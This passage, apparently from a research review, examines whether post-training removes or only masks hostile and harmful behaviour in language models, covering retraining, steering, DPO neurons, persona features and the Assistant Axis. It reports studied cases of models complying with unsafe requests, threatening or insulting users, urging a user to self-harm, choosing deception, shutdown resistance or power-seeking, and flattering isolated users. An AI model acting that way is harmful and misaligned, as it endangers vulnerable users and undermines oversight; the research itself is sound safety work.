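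In the top row of the table, the model trained on the fewest harmful pages complied most. It should have complied least if, as the team holds, harmful pages taught the models to comply and later training only covered this up. The five-point difference from ordinary pages could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected improvement. It is more likely that models comply by default with whatever they are asked, and that math training weakened their habit of refusing. If so, the experiment is good evidence that refusals are fragile, but little evidence about whether a register learned from the web comes back.

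### Insults from a retrained assistant

One study of harmless retraining did look at tone. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) retrained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Dolly and Alpaca, two public sets of everyday instructions and answers, with the safety-related questions removed. Each set had 14,624 examples. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests.

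Compliance rose substantially in every case, but it also varied considerably with the random seed. At the same stage of training, one Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the requests across seeds.

For requests for hate speech, the team also ran Perspective API on the replies. Average and maximum toxicity rose in the Mistral model but changed little in the Llama model, even though both had become more compliant. Some of Mistral's rise could come from which requests got through. The team scored only the requests that a model answered, and a model that refuses less will answer some of the nastier ones. These examples, all from models retrained on Dolly, show how far tone and refusal can diverge:

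| Request | Reply | Counted as | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults for a mother-in-law at Easter dinner | Llama: a mild remark about the economy | Compliance | 0.04 |
| The same | Mistral: a list of crude insults | Compliance | 0.90 |
| The meanest thing to say to Asian students | Llama: a scolding of the user | Refusal | 0.55 |
| The same, asked again | Llama: a xenophobic tirade | Compliance | 0.65 |

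The scolding is the most instructive of these for supportive conversations. The model called the user xenophobic and said the user should be ashamed. A refusal benchmark counts that response as a success, and the user arguably deserved the rebuke. But a model that refuses this way could harm someone who has just confessed to something, and a test that counts only refusals would not detect that risk.

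Fraser and colleagues describe these two models as instruction-tuned but link to the base versions, so it is unclear which versions they started from. The base versions would have had little post-training to undo.

The team also retrained GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI assistant, on the same kinds of data through OpenAI's service. It then complied with fewer unsafe requests than before, probably because OpenAI adds safeguards during or after such training. But it answered some hate-speech requests with threats and insults. The version trained on Dolly threatened to kill someone for voting, and in another reply, speaking as a digital assistant, it made a crude joke about the size of the user's anatomy. The team saw no replies like these from the original model.

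The everyday instructions used for retraining presumably contained no death threats, so the model's ability to write one must have survived OpenAI's post-training. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that post-training masked a hostile register in a commercial assistant, but it is thin because it consists of a few quoted replies rather than a rate, and the prompts asked for abuse. The model was still in the assistant role when it made the joke about anatomy, so its register had changed but not its persona. Neither reply is evidence that the retrained model would mock someone in distress.

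### Why harmless data can do this

To test whether retraining itself caused the damage, Fraser and colleagues retrained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage than training on answers people had written, so the content of those answers was the main cause.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific cause. Assistants sometimes refuse harmless requests because the wording resembles something dangerous. If a training set pairs such requests with ordinary helpful answers, each example pushes the model from refusing toward answering. The model might learn to answer requests of that kind, or it might learn to refuse less in general. In the second case, it also becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests that were never in the training set.

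To test this, the team built sets of harmless requests that each model was inclined to refuse, kept the original harmless answers, and compared the effect with that of ordinary instructions and of openly harmful examples. A judge model scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help):

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Harmless requests it tended to refuse | Harmful examples |
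|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The damage was greater when the model had to change its behavior more, and small when it could fit the examples by learning a narrow rule. Retraining hardly changed how often the larger Llama model refused ordinary requests (3.5%, up from 3.0%), so the model had not simply broken down.

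Training on ordinary instructions did almost no harm in Wang and colleagues' study but substantial harm in Fraser and colleagues' study. The studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,000 examples, while Fraser and colleagues used 14,624. Harmless retraining therefore doesn't always undo safety training, because the amount of text and its relation to the model's existing behavior both matter.

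Developers of counseling models have a good reason to use the riskier kind of data. In the sessions that Iftikhar and colleagues studied, a GPT model shut down the conversation when users mentioned depression or self-harm. The obvious fix is to train the model on warm, sensible answers to such messages, which teaches it to answer where it used to refuse. If Wang and colleagues are right, this training could also make the model more likely to answer a question about lethal doses. Nobody has tested this with counseling data, but a developer could easily do so by running a refusal benchmark before and after the retraining.

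Training on blunt but harmless replies might similarly make a model less polite in general. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues measured only refusal and the harmfulness of answers.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case in which including hostile text in pretraining was safer than leaving it out, although leaving it out looks safer if post-training only masks a register. They trained versions of Olmo, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant, varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice.

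Before correction, more 4chan text made the models more toxic, up to a share of 20%. After correction, the models with some 4chan text were less toxic than the model with none.

Li and colleagues explain this geometrically. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with many dimensions, and concepts tend to correspond to directions in that space. Because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap. The team defines the entanglement of a concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

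entanglement of i = maximum over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them.

Their main correction was steering, which pushes the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. When that direction is entangled with others, steering changes other traits too. For example, if the toxic direction overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, a push of 10 units away from toxicity also moves the model 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves only 3 units.

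The team tested the idea on a tiny network with 4 dimensions and 12 patterns to represent. The most even arrangement would give an entanglement of √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In the trained networks, entanglement was around 0.8 for common patterns and higher for a rare one. As the team added examples of the rare pattern, its entanglement fell toward that of the others. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in directions shared with other concepts, and seeing plenty of it gives toxicity a direction of its own.

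The evidence for this account is less direct in the Olmo models, where the team did not measure entanglement. They trained simple classifiers on the activity of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words, to see how well each one separated toxic from harmless text. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none, and more of the heads produced especially accurate classifiers. That is consistent with the geometric account, but a model could also recognize toxicity better without its concepts being less entangled.

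These are the main results on Toxigen, a set of passages about minority groups. Perspective API scored the models' continuations from 0 to 100, and the prediction error is for ordinary web text, where lower is better:

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, no 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
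| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's, so comparing the two at the same steering strength isn't quite fair. But even weak steering gave the 4chan model a lower toxicity score than strong steering gave the clean model (16.25 against 19.82), with much less damage to prediction. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data. With larger shares, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

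The last two rows are closest to what developers of assistants do. The 4chan text had hardly any benefit with training on example answers, but a substantial one with training on preferred answers, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Commercial developers use much longer versions of both methods, so the experiment doesn't show what full post-training would do.

These scores measure tone, at least in the sense of toxic writing, so the study is more relevant here than the work on refusals. But its best result came from steering, which masks toxicity without changing the weights, so switching it off returns the 4chan model's score to 49.50. That may be acceptable to a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not to one that publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without steering. The two kinds of training do change the weights, but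 the study didn't test whether their effects last by retraining the corrected models on something like arithmetic and measuring toxicity again. If the 4chan model became the more toxic one again, that would mean the earlier training had also masked its toxicity rather than removed it.

Li and colleagues attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack on the 4chan model succeeded for 38.5% of 200 requests, compared with 46% for the clean model. That gap could easily be due to chance, and the test again measured compliance rather than tone.

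The model trained without 4chan text still scored 41.40, which is consistent with its having seen hostile text elsewhere. C4 has no 4chan dump in it, but it contains many hostile pages.

### Text about good and bad AI

The largest experiment to follow a change in pretraining text through post-training varied descriptions of AI rather than hostile talk. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The team also trained a set of models with such documents added only near the end of training.

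All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The test described situations in which an AI could deceive people, resist shutdown or gain power, and offered one good and one bad choice. These are the shares of bad choices:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
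|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Extra bad AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Extra bad AI, at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Extra good AI, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Post-training shrank the differences but did not erase them. With the plain assistant prompt (middle column), the model pretrained on text about good AI still made fewer than a third as many bad choices as the ordinary model. Pretraining text can therefore affect an assistant's behavior even after post-training, at least in these choices.

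The third row resembles Li and colleagues' result. The model that read about bad AI throughout pretraining was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better after it, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation. In the fourth row, however, the bad examples came at the very end, and the model remained worse than the ordinary one even after post-training. Each model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of these differences, but the order of the text may matter as well as the amount.

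The effects on personality scores persisted less. The team used TRAIT, the multiple-choice test on which Llama's psychopathy score had jumped in the "brain rot" study. Training on text about good AI lowered the base models' scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but post-training removed most of this effect. Psychopathy scores remained somewhat higher in the models trained on ordinary text and on extra text about bad AI, but the team considers that result inconclusive, and the scores depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

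This result is mildly reassuring about viral posts. The models Xing and colleagues scored had received only 5,000 instruction examples after the posts, while Tice and colleagues used over 400 times as many conversations. Fuller post-training might have lowered Llama's score too. But articles about scheming machines are very different from viral posts, so the result may not apply to them.

Tice and colleagues also tested whether retraining on harmless data would undo post-training, and the result counts against masking. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models still made bad choices at roughly the same rate as after post-training and did not drift back toward their base versions. In contrast, Maini and colleagues had found that refusals collapsed after a little training on arithmetic.

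The two teams measured different behaviors, which may be the whole explanation. Tice and colleagues' retraining may also have been unusually gentle, because its multiple-choice questions came from data the models had already seen and its Python examples came from the same collection as the models' post-training data. Fraser and colleagues found that familiar content does much less damage than new content. A tougher test would retrain the models on a large set of human-written conversations about subjects they had not trained on.

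But when the team retrained the models on subtly dangerous medical advice, all four main versions began giving extreme answers to unrelated questions, including the one trained on text about good AI. This result can't show whether the behavior was already present but masked, because the models may have learned it from the bad advice. The risk is the same either way for someone training a health assistant on unchecked answers.

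## Whether post-training removes hostile registers: evidence inside the model

Tice and colleagues' models gave extreme answers after training on bad medical advice, but those answers could not show whether the training had taught the models something new or brought back something they had learned earlier. Researchers can sometimes tell the difference by looking inside a model. Post-training has masked the hostile register if the parts that produce insults are still there but inactive, and has removed it if those parts are gone or no longer produce insults.

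### Activations, directions and steering

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer adds to the numbers in this list, and the last layer turns them into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token.

One way to find the direction for a concept such as rudeness is to average a model's activations, which are lists of numbers, over many rude texts and over many polite ones, then subtract the polite average from the rude one. To measure how far a new text lies along this direction, researchers multiply the text's activations by the direction, entry by entry, and add up the results.

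A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns the direction in a model's activations that best separates two kinds of text. Steering, which Li and colleagues used to reduce toxicity, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations to test whether it affects the output. Steering is usually better evidence about what a model writes, because a model can hold information that it never uses in its replies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, urges care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. A model that could no longer write insults might still recognize them, and a probe for insults would still work on it. Steering can also mislead, because adding a large enough multiple can produce text that the model would never write in ordinary use.

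### Toxic components after preference training

The best-known study of what training does to toxicity inside a model is by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They worked with GPT-2 medium, which has 4,096 neurons in each layer. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the activations and adds an arrow of its own:

contribution of neuron i = f(kᵢ · x) × vᵢ

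Here x is the vector of current activations, kᵢ is the pattern that triggers the neuron, and vᵢ is the vector the neuron adds. The function f lets positive values through and shrinks most negative ones to nearly zero. Comparing vᵢ with the model's representation of each word shows which words the neuron makes more likely.

To find the toxic neurons, the team trained a probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labeled toxic or harmless. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The team picked the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest in direction to the probe's. Several of these neurons promoted obscenities. One promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", another "whining", "idiots" and "smug", and a third "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Words like these express contempt, which is closer to the hostile register than swearing is.

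Next they trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of learning from preferred answers. For each prompt, the model received one harmless and one toxic continuation, and training minimized this quantity:

−log σ(β × [log(harmless now / harmless before) − log(toxic now / toxic before)])

"Now" and "before" are the probabilities that the current and the original model give to each continuation. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to the original. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs. The team then scored the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts known to draw very toxic text:

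| Version of GPT-2 medium | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 |
| Original, one toxic neuron's arrow subtracted | 0.305 |
| Original, probe direction subtracted | 0.245 |
| After preference training | 0.208 |
| After preference training, seven toxic neurons amplified | 0.458 |

Preference training halved the toxicity but left the toxic neurons' weights almost unchanged. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction, every part of the model scored above 0.99 against its original. The toxic neurons became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations away from the patterns that trigger them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to bypass its toxic components. They suspect this happened because training penalized departures from the original model, which discouraged larger changes.

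In the confirming test, shown in the last row, they made seven toxic neurons much easier to trigger, and the old toxicity returned with no loss of fluency. This shows that the neurons could still produce toxic output, but it doesn't quite meet the definition of masking, which requires recovery by context or modest retraining. Strongly amplifying toxic neurons might also make a model toxic even if preference training had worked in some other way.

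### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested the explanation on four base models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after preference training and changed nothing else. If quieting those neurons were the main mechanism, this would reproduce most of the reduction in toxicity.

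| Model | Toxicity before | After preference training | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the effect, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. (The scores come from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.) The rest came from slight shifts in neurons throughout each network. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons pushed less toward toxicity after training and the others pushed more, so the improvement was the net result. Copying over only the helpful shifts reduced toxicity more than preference training did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. This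 is a useful check, but the team chose those neurons because they had shifted in the right direction, so a good match was likely.

The two papers disagree about where the change happens, but both describe masking. Yang and colleagues write that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and infer that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. The masking claim fits their finding that the weights barely changed. The inference about small disturbances is less certain, because a change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons might be harder to undo than one that depends on seven neurons.

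They also split GPT-2's toxicity into three directions and found that the same neuron often pushed toward one kind of toxicity and away from another. Preference training could therefore suppress obscenity more than contempt, and a single toxicity score would not show the difference. A blocklist had a similar effect on DialoGPT's training data, removing most of the swearing but leaving much of the contempt.

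Both studies used one training method, and others may work differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six methods in three model architectures. DPO and a related method often distorted how a model represents the difference between preferred and rejected answers. Two others largely preserved the original representation, and the remaining two tended to make the difference easier to read. The results also varied with the architecture. The study did not focus on toxicity, but its results are a good reason not to assume that every assistant's post-training resembles Lee and colleagues' experiment.

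### Trying to erase the difference

If ordinary preference training leaves the mechanisms that produce toxic text in place, developers could try to remove them directly. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2 and Gemma 2B against a small classifier. The classifier learns to distinguish toxic from harmless continuations using the model's activations at each token, while the model learns to make the two indistinguishable. A second objective keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model.

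On the kind of text used in training, the team's method lowered the smallest GPT-2 model's toxicity to 0.096, compared with 0.151 after DPO. The team also retrained the corrected models on either ten toxic examples or a thousand harmless ones, which is close to the retraining test for removal. They report that their method resisted the return of toxicity better than the alternatives.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to removal, but it might also make a model worse at recognizing abuse. Filtering toxic pages out of pretraining data had that effect in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. Sepahvand and colleagues checked general language ability on Wikipedia text, which would not reveal such a loss.

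### A toxic persona and several sarcastic ones

GPT-2 was never trained as an assistant, so studying it can't show what survives post-training in a commercial chatbot. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a commercial model, GPT-4o. They retrained it on wrong answers in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, one retrained model suggested robbing a bank.

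To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which 64 were active for any token. They trained it on the GPT-4o base model's activations on pretraining text, then applied it to the assistant. It still picked out features that influenced the assistant's replies, which suggests that much of the base model's internal structure survived post-training.

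The team steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after retraining on bad answers, and identified the ten that most strongly controlled malicious behavior. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime airmen joking about their attacks. Steering toward it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and steering away from it suppressed the retrained models' malicious answers.

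Six of the other nine features involve sarcasm, at least loosely:

| Feature | Text that activates it |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic advice | Satirical passages that recommend reckless or unethical schemes |
| Sarcasm and satire | Mocking remarks in reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| Understatement | Stories that play down serious events |
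| Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences |

The last is probably the closest to the hostile register. The words most closely tied to it include "pathetic", "dreadful" and "lousy". An assistant that has gone through full commercial post-training can therefore still contain features for mockery and contempt that affect its output when activated, which fits masking well.

It is less clear where these features came from. The examples are mostly fiction, satire, reviews and quoted speech, with few signs of forum quarrels. But the researchers took them from a public sample of WebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to, not their comments to each other. Even a feature that responded strongly to Reddit arguments would therefore have few of them among its examples.

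The experiment looked for features that make a model malicious in general, so it could easily have missed one that makes replies to grieving people slightly curt. Only about four of the 44 test questions came from a vulnerable user, such as someone who might be pregnant and whose partner had vanished.

One result in the paper's appendix is much more relevant to such users. OpenAI trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults. This model gave malicious answers to the test questions 7% of the time. About half of these answers urged a user who had asked how to handle an ordinary life problem to kill themselves, and most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions. Further training on harmless human-written text raised the rate of malicious answers as much as threefold.

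Here a capable model was hostile to people seeking advice, without provocation. Post-training is a more likely source of this hostility than pretraining, because the developers had trained the model to supply insults on request. Wang and colleagues describe the behavior as an unintended generalization from that training. So a model's tendency to answer someone in trouble cruelly need not come from pretraining, although pretraining text presumably supplied the language.

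### Tracing the features to web pages

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They retrained each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy retrained on good advice from the same field. When asked general questions, the models retrained on harmful advice gave malicious answers 17% to 35% of the time.

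In all four models, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become more active, while features for refusals, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity had become less active. The weakened features may matter more for a model that talks with distressed people. In the medical version of Llama, strengthening a single feature for the assistant's role cut malicious answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

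The team then looked for web pages that activate the features that can cause malicious answers. They took a million pages from an open corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top pages came mainly from blogs and opinion posts about politics or morality, and from fan sites describing fictional characters. Villains and domination were common themes. The pages that activated the sarcasm features covered many subjects but shared a tone of irony, mockery and cynical criticism. These features seem to track a way of talking rather than a topic, which supports treating hostility as a register. The results also suggest that models may have learned as much mockery from columnists and fan sites as from forums.

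The evidence is correlational, however. The four models' actual training data are secret, and a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it. Vetter and colleagues also gave every topic equal weight, so their sample can't show which sources matter most in a real corpus.

To test whether the pages could bring out the behavior, they turned the top pages for three of the features into answers to suitable questions, keeping the human writing, and retrained models on them. At most 4.6% of the retrained models' answers were malicious, in a case where 32% of answers were incoherent. When models were retrained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same pages, the malicious share reached 10.4% in the largest model, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Model-written pairs based on random pages led to 4.0% malicious answers. Wang and colleagues had likewise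 found that human-written data, even data full of errors, barely activated the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o.

This is mildly reassuring for developers, because it suggests that a batch of angry blog posts will not readily make an assistant malicious. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the persona forms in pretraining and that model-written answers attach it to the assistant's role. They leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing is responsible. They also cite a 2026 critique by Gupta and colleagues, who consider the kind of test they use for malicious answers unrealistic and sensitive to design choices such as scoring thresholds.

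### Finding the Assistant Axis

Those studies began with deliberately corrupted models. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead examines where the normal assistant character sits among the others a model can play, and whether ordinary conversation can move the model away from it. It covers three open assistants: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They used Claude to help list 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive mind. Each model played each role under five instructions and answered the same 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer stayed in character. The team discarded answers that failed to do so, then averaged the activations for each role, separating full from partial role-playing. Each role could therefore produce up to two averages, and the total ranged from 377 to 463 depending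 on the model.

They then looked for the directions along which these points differed most. In all three models, the main one ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to consultants, reviewers and analysts. The model's ordinary assistant character sat almost at the professional end. To measure this directly, the team defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of two averages:

axis = average activations as the ordinary assistant − average activations over all fully played roles

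A reply with a high value on this axis resembles the assistant, and a reply with a low value resembles the average of everyone else. The team repeated the process with 240 traits in place of roles. These traits were closest to and furthest from each model's ordinary assistant:

| Model | Closest traits | Furthest traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | Poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
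| Qwen 3 32B | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | Flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | Edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

The traits furthest from Llama's assistant could describe a forum quarrel, but their distance doesn't show that post-training pushed them away. A patient, diplomatic character would be far from a sarcastic one however it came about. Gemma's assistant is also about as far from poetry and romance, which aren't hostile, as it is from pettiness.

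### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues tested whether this arrangement predates post-training by running the role-playing answers from Gemma's assistant version through its base model. The first three main directions were nearly the same in both models, scoring 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is identical, and the points for individual roles matched at above 0.99. Because the base model was processing text that the assistant had written, this shows that it can distinguish the characters but doesn't show that it would play them equally well.

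Steering gave more direct evidence. The team pushed base versions of Gemma and Llama toward the assistant end and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The steered models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. The assistant character seems to draw on helpful people who already appeared in the base models' training text. The corpora that contain hostile writing evidently also supply much of the character that replaces it.

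### Drift in therapy-like conversations

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. In each area, they invented five kinds of user with 20 topics each, and a frontier model played the user for up to 15 turns. That made 100 conversations per area for each assistant, and they repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

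All three assistants stayed near their usual place on the axis in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Emotional disclosures, such as a user describing how badly their hands had shaken in a pottery class, were among the messages that moved them. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept them in place.

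The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and less on its previous position. If so, the drift is more a response to continuing emotional talk than a self-reinforcing process, and a practical question could bring the assistant back.

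This is some of the strongest evidence that sensitive dialogue changes which character a model is playing, which is one part of the chain. The users were simulated, though people checked the transcripts. The models were smaller than the leading systems and did no extended reasoning before answering. The finding may not carry over to current commercial assistants.

### Activation capping

The team also tried to hold the assistant in place with a rule they call activation capping:

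h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. The threshold τ is the lowest position the rule allows. If h's position is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers, v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 4. If h is (5, 0), its position along v is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, which is 1 too low. The rule adds 1 × v and gives (5.6, 0.8), whose position is 3.36 + 0.64 = 4. If h is (5, 5), its position is 7 and the rule doesn't change it. Unlike ordinary steering, capping therefore changes the activations only when their position is below τ.

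Lu and colleagues set τ at about the assistant's average position and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The rule cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on requests to adopt a harmful character. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

Lu and colleagues also applied capping to a conversation between Llama and a simulated user in distress. Without capping, the user grew attached to the model. Llama first said it was there to assist, but later wrote that it had never interacted with anyone like this user. When the user withdrew from other people and showed signs of a crisis, Llama encouraged them. With capping and the same user messages, Llama stayed warm but recognized the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Lu and colleagues do not present the capped replies as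 ideal care. Because they replayed fixed messages, the user also could not respond to the better answers.

### Companions and mystics

None of the drifted models in these case studies became hostile to the user. In another conversation, Qwen promised an isolated person "I will be with you forever" and supported their wish to cut themselves off from others. In a third, Qwen called a user who had come to believe they had uncovered a theory of AI consciousness a pioneer, and dismissed their family's worries. These replies are dangerous because they are so agreeable, and a toxicity classifier would not flag them. They resemble the endorsement that became more common when Chi and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to act as a close friend.

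Steering the models away from the assistant persona did not make them write like hostile forum posters either. Qwen often invented a human life, with a birthplace and years of professional experience. When steered further, the models tended toward mystical, theatrical prose. When Gemma was playing a judge and was asked who it was, it said it was the gavel.

This is partly because the axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, and there are many ways to be far from it. In the same study, an angel and a demon were about equally distant from the assistant, although the demon led to more harmful answers. A low value therefore shows that post-training has anchored the assistant loosely, but not that the model becomes hostile when it drifts. The user's tone probably affects which character it drifts toward. An affectionate, lonely user seems to draw out a devoted companion, and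 an insulting one might draw out something nastier, but the simulated conversations did not compare the two.

Lu and colleagues' data would allow a more direct test, because they had already computed a direction for each trait, including sarcastic, petty and flippant. Measuring the therapy-like conversations along those directions would show whether a drifting model moves toward mockery. Repeating the conversations with angry users would show whether the user's tone affects that movement.
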